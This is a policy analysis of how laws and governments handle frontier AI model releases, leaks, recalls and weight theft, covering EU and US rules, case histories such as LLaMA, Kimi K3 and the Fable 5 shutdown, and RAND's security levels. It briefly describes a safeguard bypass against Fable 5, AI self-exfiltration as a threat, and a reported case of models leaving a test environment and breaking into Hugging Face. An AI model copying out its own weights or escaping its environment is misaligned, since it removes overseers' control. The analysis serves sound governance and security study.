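People who alter a published model are mostly free of these duties. As the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a modification meets this test if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards uses a tiny fraction of that, so under the rule of thumb, someone who does so would not become the provider. A regulator could still argue that the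 removal significantly changes the systemic risk.

If an unreleased model is leaked, the duties that depend on a market release may never begin. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supply is free. An angry employee who posts the weights is arguably not engaged in commerce, and in that case nobody has placed the model on the market.

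### Theft as a reportable incident

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, addresses theft in two places. Large developers must describe in a published framework how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. All developers of frontier models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

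Exfiltration of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency quietly copied a model and used it for espionage, the developer would not have to report it under that heading. A report made after an injury is still useful to prosecutors, but it comes too late to warn other developers with the same security flaw, or hospitals and utilities that might have patched their systems had they known who had the model.

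The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It covered theft, inadvertent release and even "escape" of the weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that largely adopted California's definitions but kept the 72-hour reporting deadline. Developers will therefore have to report sooner in New York than in California, but about a similarly narrow set of events.

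The European Code is stricter here than either American statute. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code counts exfiltration of model weights as such a breach, even if no one is injured.

These reports do not affect the stolen copy, but a regulator has to learn of a theft before it can respond by making an exception for selected defenders.

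### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California nearly enacted a much stronger law, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Newsom vetoed a month later. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

Publishers of open weights objected that they could not shut down other people's copies. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted the point. The final text limited the shutdown requirement to the training run and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to copies outside the developer's control.

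The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care that neither a model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies and lightly fine-tuned ones, so a developer that published a model would have remained responsible for copies it could not shut down. This was coherent because it placed the whole burden on the decision to publish, when the developer could still choose not to. Open-weight developers had the most reason to fear this part of the bill. Separately, the bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's machines, which might have stopped some copies that no developer controlled.

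Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. Neither the bill's successor, SB 53, nor the RAISE Act includes a shutdown requirement.

### Voluntary access in Washington

The executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement for AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, including for the publication of models.

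It contains nothing on recovering or disabling a copy that has got out, but two of its provisions apply no matter who holds the model. One tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which works equally well against someone using a downloaded model. The other creates a clearinghouse to find and check software flaws and distribute patches, which protects a network whatever model the attacker has.

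Officials had 60 days to turn the bargain into a detailed framework. They finished it in August but were still keeping it secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, both American and Chinese. MacCarthy attributes this partly to lobbying by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association, which were trying to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models.

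If that account is right, the government reviews only the releases it could later reverse. MacCarthy gives Meta as an example. During a security test, a testing contractor's mistake let Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which MacCarthy says would exempt that version from the review.

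The framework may be less voluntary for hosted models than it looks. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released them widely only after the administration gave the go-ahead in July. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, concluded in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the federal government now decides when powerful models come out, without a statute or published standards. In October, Conner (2026) still listed the range of models covered as an unknown in *The Many Open Questions*.

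Two episodes are weak evidence of a system, but they show that a large developer will delay a launch when officials ask. Officials' leverage depends on the developer controlling access to the model, so they have none over a model whose weights are already public.

### Export controls and published weights

Export controls are also a weak tool against open weights because American rules have long excluded published material. The Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote the first export rule for model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule covered certain closed weights but not published ones. A company would have needed a licence to send a powerful model privately to some customers abroad, but not to publish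 its weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

One practical justification for the exclusion is that export controls cannot keep model weights from particular recipients if anyone can download them. This is a good reason not to control weights that are already public. It does not explain why the first publication should be exempt, since that is the last point at which control could work.

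The arguments against restricting the first publication of model weights rest on the value of open research and on the First Amendment. A law that requires official permission to publish is a prior restraint, the kind of limit on speech that American courts distrust most. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, according to Vagle (2026) in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. The arguments that they do are that researchers publish weights to share their work with other researchers, and that some courts have treated source code as protected expression. The argument that they don't is that people run weights like a machine rather than read them to learn what their author thinks.

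Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for the answer. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen and bear the burden of proof there. These requirements are awkward for dangerous models, because thorough testing takes time and a judge who wrongly allows publication cannot correct the mistake. But they would stop officials from holding a model back indefinitely without giving reasons, which is Conner's complaint about the present arrangement.

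### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's reply

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a statute to replace this improvised approach. It would give the government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. In July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that other countries would not follow American rules if the US slowed itself down. Axios read this as a direct reply to Anthropic and summed up his view as a warning about approval requirements that Beijing will never accept.

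Anthropic's plan is attractive because it would block a dangerous model before release, the only time when a block is sure to work. A block then stops published and hosted models equally well, whereas a recall works only on hosted ones. Unlike liability, it also does not depend on the developer being rich enough to pay for a disaster. A small laboratory that gives its weights away may have almost no revenue to fine, but an order not to publish still binds it. A statute can also set out the tests in advance and let a company challenge the result, and the export-control order in June did neither.

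Sacks's argument is better than his slogans suggest. A block would certainly hurt American developers and their customers, including the people who defend networks, while its benefit would last only until someone abroad published an equivalent model. If customers then switched to the foreign model, the US government would lose its influence over safeguards as well as the business. Sacks also suspects that companies that ask for regulation want to keep out rivals. Anthropic would benefit from a rule that most burdens developers who publish their models, because it hosts its own.

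How persuasive this is depends on how far ahead the blocked model is. Kimi K3 took first place on a test of front-end coding, which covers what users see on a web page. That skill is commercially important, but it is little evidence that a rival could match a restricted model at breaking into networks or designing a pathogen. AISI's comparison from the same month found open-weight models still months behind in cyber ability. A one-month test that blocked only models well ahead of anything downloadable would gain useful time, but a test that routinely held up models whose equivalents the public could soon download from Moonshot would mostly hurt American firms. Sacks favours "addressing risks in a targeted way", which leaves some room for a test limited to models that are well ahead.

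### Testing as a condition of market access

In response to Sacks, MacCarthy proposes that any model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, should have to meet American safety requirements before anyone can offer it in the United States. Moonshot does not need the US government's permission to publish a model in Beijing, but like most companies, it would rather not lose American customers.

A rule of this kind can be useful without stopping every copy. Ordinary businesses would avoid a banned model, and American law reaches the large hosting sites and cloud companies that most users rely on. More importantly, a developer that expects to fail the test has a reason to change the model before publishing it, while it still can. MacCarthy also thinks the requirement would give Washington something to bargain with in talks with China, and that exempting open models gives up this leverage.

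Tse and colleagues recommend testing an open model with its safeguards stripped out as well as intact. This answers the common objection that testing an open model is pointless when users can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy answers it less well, by arguing that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models by distilling or fine-tuning them. This is the weakest part of his case, because a host can notice such attempts and close the account.

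The plan is also less effective against a developer that isn't seeking American customers. A state laboratory that publishes a model for prestige, or to undercut American companies, loses no sales when the US government bans the model.

The EU already has much of what MacCarthy wants, since its rules cover both foreign and open-weight models. The main difference is that European developers largely judge their own models, and no official has to approve a release beforehand.

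### Models that never reach the market

A rule tied to release does not apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. The developer might use it for months to write software or build the next model. During that time someone could steal the weights, which are probably at their most valuable then because nobody else has a substitute.

European law covers this period only in part, and its texts are not fully consistent. Under Recital 97, obligations begin when a model goes on the market, and models that a company uses for purely internal processes are generally exempt. But the recital also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission takes a broad view. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and a developer that can foresee crossing the compute threshold must notify the Commission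 within two weeks, which may be before training ends. Its *General FAQ* adds that internal use counts as placing on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union.

A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe should therefore protect it from the first day of training. The law is much less clear for an American company that trains a model only to speed up its own research. The company could argue that the model never enters the European market and serves no outside customer. If someone then stole the weights, the company might have no clear duty to report the theft to the Commission.

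SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Its duties apply to a developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model. The biggest developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, by default every three months. The office can read these summaries but cannot order a developer to stop. At the federal level, the 30 days of government access lead up to a planned release to partners, so they have no start date if a developer plans no such release. Anthropic's proposal, as Axios describes it, would likewise give the government power only over releases.

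One way to close the gap is to write frontier AI statutes that cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A company above a certain size would have security and reporting duties for everything in its data centres, released or not, and no one would need to decide when a model had reached the market. This approach suits theft well, because a few large firms hold the models most worth stealing. It suits publication less well, because a small firm can fine-tune a large model that someone else published and upload the result, and a law covering only large developers would not apply to that firm.

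## Case records of releases, leaks and withdrawals

Between 2019 and 2026, developers and governments tried several times to hold back or withdraw a language model. In six of the seven cases compared in the table, the weights became public and nobody recovered them.

| Case | What came out | Control before | What people tried afterwards | What stayed in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI published four versions over nine months | OpenAI kept the larger versions private | Nothing, since OpenAI meant to publish | All four versions and an independent replica |
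| LLaMA, 2023 | Someone leaked Meta's weights | Only approved researchers could get them | Takedown requests to hosting sites | The leaked files |
| Mistral's model, January 2024 | A customer's employee leaked a compressed copy | A few customers had it | A request for credit | The leaked file and conversions of it |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Microsoft researchers published the weights | An internal release process | Microsoft deleted the files | Copies that users had saved |
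| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek published the weights | DeepSeek had sole custody | Governments blocked the app | The weights and altered versions |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic offered hosted access only | Anthropic controlled access and safeguards | A US order led Anthropic to switch both off for 18 days | No known copies |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Moonshot offered hosted access, then published the weights | Moonshot had sole custody for 11 more days | Threats of sanctions and a disclosure plan | The weights |

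### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs of English. OpenAI initially withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version with 124 million weights immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Between the first and last releases, OpenAI worked with outside research groups that studied possible misuse. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

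OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model was an early attempt to gain option value by waiting. But the public could not use the full model yet, so much of what OpenAI learned came from weaker versions. In August two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone could therefore download a rough equivalent more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

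Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also replicated the model, had decided earlier that summer not to publish his version after talking to OpenAI. Preventing publication this way would have required persuading everyone else who had the skill and the $50,000 needed to replicate it.

### Two leaks by trusted recipients

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later somebody shared the files through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, and posted the link on the message board 4chan. A torrent has no central server, so Meta could not ask a single company to remove it. Meta got Hugging Face to delete uploaded copies within days, and later in March GitHub removed a download script after Meta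 made a copyright complaint.

The takedowns made LLaMA less convenient to find. Meanwhile, on 13 March, a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a chatbot it had made from the smallest LLaMA model for less than $600. Stanford soon closed its public demonstration, citing costs and safety problems, but the training data and code stayed online, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the work. In July Meta released a stronger successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so the restriction on the old model hardly mattered anymore.

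A model from the French developer Mistral leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a compressed copy to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He commented on the page to suggest that the uploader credit the company, but did not demand the file's removal. Mistral had less reason to object because the model was old and the company published the weights of other models itself. The copy carried a watermark, which may help a developer identify the customer that leaked a file but does not stop anyone from running it.

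Mistral had deliberately given the leaked weights to the customer. The person who leaked Meta's weights has never been publicly identified, but was most likely an approved researcher. Neither leak required a break-in, which is a serious problem for any plan that widens access by giving copies to vetted laboratories.

### WizardLM-2 and the missed test

On 15 April 2024 a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later. The team said it had accidentally missed toxicity testing, a required step that measures how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again. By then users had saved the weights and were uploading them elsewhere.

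Microsoft was also in a weaker legal position than Meta. It had published the largest version under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants irrevocable copyright permission, so it had little basis for accusing people of infringement if they shared the model.

WizardLM-2 is a clear example of a release that made a testing rule moot. Microsoft had the rule and its staff accepted it, but they missed a required test by mistake. Somebody noticed within about a day, which is faster than most regulators could manage. The test was for offensive text, and missing a test for help with biological weapons would have been much worse.

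### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025 under a permissive licence. R1 worked through problems at length before answering and came close to the best American hosted models in mathematics and programming. R Street's *Model Panic*, an essay that defends open models, calls R1's release "a strategic shock" for American policymakers.

Within ten days Italy's data-protection authority acted against DeepSeek's app over the company's handling of personal data, and other governments soon barred the app from official devices. People could still run the weights on their own machines, because these measures affected only the hosted service, which sent users' data to China. Microsoft put R1 on its own cloud, and in February the American search company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship.

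The US government was also slow to publish what it knew about R1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the model within a week of its release, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author was in charge of AI diplomacy at the State Department. Commerce's leaders then held back the results for months. Faster publication could not have kept R1 out of circulation, but it would have helped companies decide whether to use it.

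### Kimi K3 before the weights came out

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in two steps. On 16 July 2026 it opened hosted access and promised to release the weights on 27 July, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). For the eleven days in between, outsiders could test the model while only Moonshot held the weights, which is when a pre-deployment rule should be useful.

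UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. One of the two tests the report describes was "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network. K3 reached step 17 on average. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests, averaged 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models had done so in six and seven.

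The other test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the strongest models achieved it for 20 on average.

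K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. An ordinary criminal might therefore have got more help from K3 than the scores suggest, because the stronger US models would often have refused.

By the usual statistical standard, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 44 per cent. An attacker can also keep trying. If the true rate were 10 per cent and attempts were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65 per cent of the time. A law that failed any model able to complete the attack would have to specify how many attempts count and how many successes are too many.

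UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended business systems if someone gave it initial access and directed it to attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize K3 for setting off alarms. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited the tests the agencies could run, and the agencies based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

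### Why the test could not stop the release

Neither agency had authority over Moonshot. AISI cannot halt a deployment even in Britain, and Just Security notes that CAISI's parent standards agency cannot make its guidelines binding. After the evaluation appeared, the Hugging Face release page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), still showed a countdown with less than two days left.

Only the Chinese government had direct authority over Moonshot. Companies in China must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before they offer an AI service to the public, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Three days before the weights came out, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on open-weight models. Beijing did not stop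 this release. Until 27 July, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, but the governments that had tested the model had no jurisdiction to order it to.

Even a regulator with the power to block K3 might have allowed its release. K3 was better at attacking networks than GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, but far weaker than the strongest hosted models. A regulator who considered only marginal risk would have compared K3 with GLM-5.2, and might have judged six more steps on a simulated network too small a difference to justify a ban. A regulator who worried about successive small increases in risk could reasonably have blocked it.

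Moonshot published the weights on schedule, in files totalling 1.56 terabytes. The programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog that seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The licence requires a hosting business to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. This gives Moonshot some influence over large hosts that obey the law.

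### Washington's response

American officials had considered restricting Chinese models a year earlier. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans, including an order that would have made American hosts liable for security breaches and a proposal to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Officials who wanted light regulation blocked them all. K3's hosted launch revived the idea of a ban.

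The administration wanted to act against Moonshot without attacking open-weight models in general, so it focused on how the company had trained K3. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such conduct, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

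Uren cites two specialists, one of them an OpenAI employee, who doubted that distillation explained K3's performance. The timing gives their doubts some support, at least for Anthropic's Fable 5, the model that officials named. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when K3 launched, which is little time to build a model around its answers but enough to use them in the last stages of training.

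Sanctions might deter Moonshot from doing the same again, but they would not remove K3 from anyone's computer. Being on the Entity List did not stop Z.ai, listed under its other name, Zhipu, from publishing GLM-5.2.

The White House's voluntary testing framework, finished in August, explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By November the administration was considering a measure milder than a ban, which would require American companies that use Chinese models to say so publicly, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support, and the government had not yet punished any Chinese developer over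 its models.

Disclosure could affect a company like Airbnb, which has a reputation to protect and uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service, but a criminal would not post a notice. Airbnb replied that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. That addresses the concern about data going to China, but a disclosure notice would not tell customers whether the model was safe. Just Security argues that labels mean little without published test results.

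A stronger measure took effect on 19 November, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences meant to limit Chinese companies' access to large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses that access entirely. Z.ai's next flagship was already late, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. Four months after K3's release, the measures with the clearest effect were those aimed at future models.

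### The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had much more power over a hosted American model, as it had shown in June. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one.

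Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That evening Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message a minute later, so Anthropic had removed the model from public use in under five hours. The shutdown also covered customers who used the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

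Because Anthropic still had custody of the models, it could also bring them back gradually and with changes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time.

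It is much less clear that the shutdown prevented any harm. The government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. If the finding is right, though, the order removed a capability that attackers could easily get elsewhere and interrupted the work of security teams using Mythos 5.

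Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access to it. The improved classifier flagged more harmless programming requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users also complained of blocked answers to basic biology questions. Anthropic later warned in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

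Competitors took advantage of the order. Z.ai gave its paying subscribers GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, and published the weights on 16 June (Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). R Street reports that Z.ai's founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own system as free from the risk of export controls.

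Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. The order may have influenced when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and how it advertised it, but a model with 753 billion weights takes too long to train for Z.ai to have built it in response.

GLM-5.2 was a better substitute for some jobs than for others. On 17 June it ranked second among models for building web pages, behind only Fable 5, which nobody could use that week, so a web developer who had lost Fable 5 could switch to it with little loss. It averaged only 11 of 32 steps on the simulated network, so it could not give an attacker the abilities of Mythos 5. The shutdown therefore gave ordinary customers a reason to try an open-weight model, while the most dangerous capabilities stayed out of public reach.

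Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that foreign governments and companies learned from the order not to depend on American AI. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. They report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Much of that rise may have come before June, and low prices would explain it even if trust in American AI had not fallen.

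### Cases that left no record

Seven cases are too few to estimate any rate, and these seven are well known because they involved famous companies or caused public controversy. Only one is a recall of a hosted model. In another recall, a different government might act more slowly than the US did in June, or the developer might contest the order in court.

The leaks came to light because somebody posted the files publicly, so the known cases probably over-represent careless employees and enthusiasts and leave out spies. The record may also leave out successful withdrawals. If a developer published the wrong file and deleted it before anyone downloaded it, there would probably be no news story.

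The early models GPT-2, LLaMA and WizardLM-2 had little ability to help with serious attacks, so the absence of a known disaster after their release is weak evidence about models that can complete a simulated network intrusion. To get better evidence on withdrawals, researchers could list every model, famous or not, that publishers deleted from a site such as Hugging Face in a given year and search for surviving copies of each.

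## Security studies of weight theft

A thief who wants to use a model has good reason to keep the copy secret, unlike the people behind the known leaks. The rule against releasing that model then keeps it from everyone except the thief, and the regulator may not know about the theft.

A regulator has to estimate how likely it is that someone has stolen a copy of the model, and how much of the possible harm that thief could do. In the earlier worked example, permanent hosting was better than immediate publication as long as the chance of a substitute was below about 23 per cent. A stolen copy can be counted as a substitute, weighted by the share of the harm its holder could do. Suppose the regulator thinks it 50 per cent likely that a state has copied the model, and that this state would account for 40 per cent of the harm. Multiplying the two gives 20 per cent, so hosting is still slightly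 better. If ordinary criminals are the main danger, theft by a state is a poor reason to publish, even if the regulator is certain it happened.

### Who might steal a model, and why

Banerjee's short essay *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists the reasons an attacker might have. These reasons lead to very different outcomes for a rule against release.

| Thief | Likely use of the copy | Who gets the capability | How a regulator might find out |
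|---|---|---|---|
| A state that hoards | Surveillance, weapons work or faster AI research | One government | Through its own spies, or never |
| A criminal who sells | Sale, or blackmail of the developer | The buyers and anyone they pass it to | A buyer talks, or the developer reports a demand |
| An insider who publishes | Posting the files online | Everyone with suitable hardware | From the posting, probably within days |
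| An AI system that copies itself out | Running where the developer cannot control it | The system, and anyone who finds the copy | From unusual network traffic, or from what the system does later |

Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish a stolen model, because publishing it would harm the state's diplomatic relations and the developer could easily recognise its own work. The best target for a state would be a model that nobody can buy yet, especially one that speeds up AI research. The state would then have the model before the developer had asked for permission to release it, so the rule against release would not deny the state access.

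Criminals have less motive to steal model weights than the weights' value suggests. A thief could not undercut the developer's service, which runs on far more hardware. Other governments might pay more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts that the weights are worth much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. Each sale adds a holder who might resell the model or get caught with it. Blackmailing the developer might pay better, and a developer that paid would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

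If an insider posts a model's weights publicly, the pre-deployment rule is moot for that model, no matter who uses it. The regulator at least knows about the leak and can start warning potential victims.

Self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its own weights to machines outside its developer's control, differs from the other cases because it doesn't require a human thief. Police would have nobody to arrest at first, and a law written for people who release models might not cover the event. The copy would still need a lot of computing power, and whoever owns the hardware could switch it off. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that in July 2026 OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, but a model can act outside its test environment while its weights stay on the developer's servers.

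Distillation is a separate problem from weight theft because it does not involve taking the weights. American agencies warned about it in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### RAND's 38 routes and five security levels

Most later work on weight theft starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They identified 38 distinct ways to get at a model's weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. These include hacking, bribing staff, tampering with equipment from suppliers and breaking into the building.

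RAND listed an attack route if it found evidence of a real attack of that type on some digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. It then assessed how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker and matched five security levels to those classes.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
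|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 routes. A high score means that an attacker of the given class could probably use the route. The scores don't measure how often attackers try, so nobody can calculate a yearly probability of theft from them.

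RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect than other AI secrets. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so defenders are more likely to notice someone copying them out. Most people and programs that use a model don't need full access to its weights, so a developer can put them behind an interface that answers requests without releasing them. RAND also noted that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. The European Code of Practice likewise ends a developer's duty to protect weights once they are published.

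### Less time to notice a transfer

Large file sizes have since become a weaker protection against weight theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an attacker could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 for transfer with little loss of quality. In their model of a theft over a network, this cuts the time needed from months to days.

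The model gives a thief's chance of finishing unnoticed as

(1 − p)^T

where *p* is the chance that defenders notice on any given day and *T* is the number of days the transfer takes. Suppose a transfer would take 160 days without compression and defenders have a 1 per cent chance of noticing each day. They would catch it in time with a probability of about 80 per cent. If the files are 16 times smaller, the transfer takes ten days and the probability falls to about 10 per cent. At 100 times smaller it is under 2 per cent. To get back to 80 per cent in the ten-day case, the defenders would need a daily chance of about 15 per cent, so a monthly review of the logs would be nearly useless.

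The lower end of the range is better supported than the upper end. A model with 1.5 billion weights lost less than two percentage points on a test of general knowledge after 16-fold compression. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent after roughly tenfold compression, although the researchers put far less effort into restoring it. The figures of 100 and above come from a pattern in a 70-billion-weight model that the researchers did not fully test.

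The calculation also assumes the attacker is already inside the server and has reached the unencrypted weights, which may be the hardest part of the theft. It keeps the daily chance of detection fixed no matter how active the thief is. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which probably makes fast thefts look safer for the thief than they are.

### Stealing methods instead of weights

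RAND's newer study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), examines the techniques and design knowledge that developers use to make AI systems better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A laboratory that stole two years of these improvements could in principle train an equivalent model with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

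In this kind of theft, the victim keeps the original model. The thief still needs time and hardware to train a substitute model, but no watermark or file comparison would connect the substitute with the victim. A rule against releasing the original loses value, just as it does when a competitor catches up honestly.

The study lists 44 routes and five "insight security levels", which build on the security levels for weights. The experts rated human spying and the defenders' own lapses as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Technical controls do little to stop an employee from giving away a valuable idea in conversation at a conference, or a visitor from reading a few lines of code off a screen.

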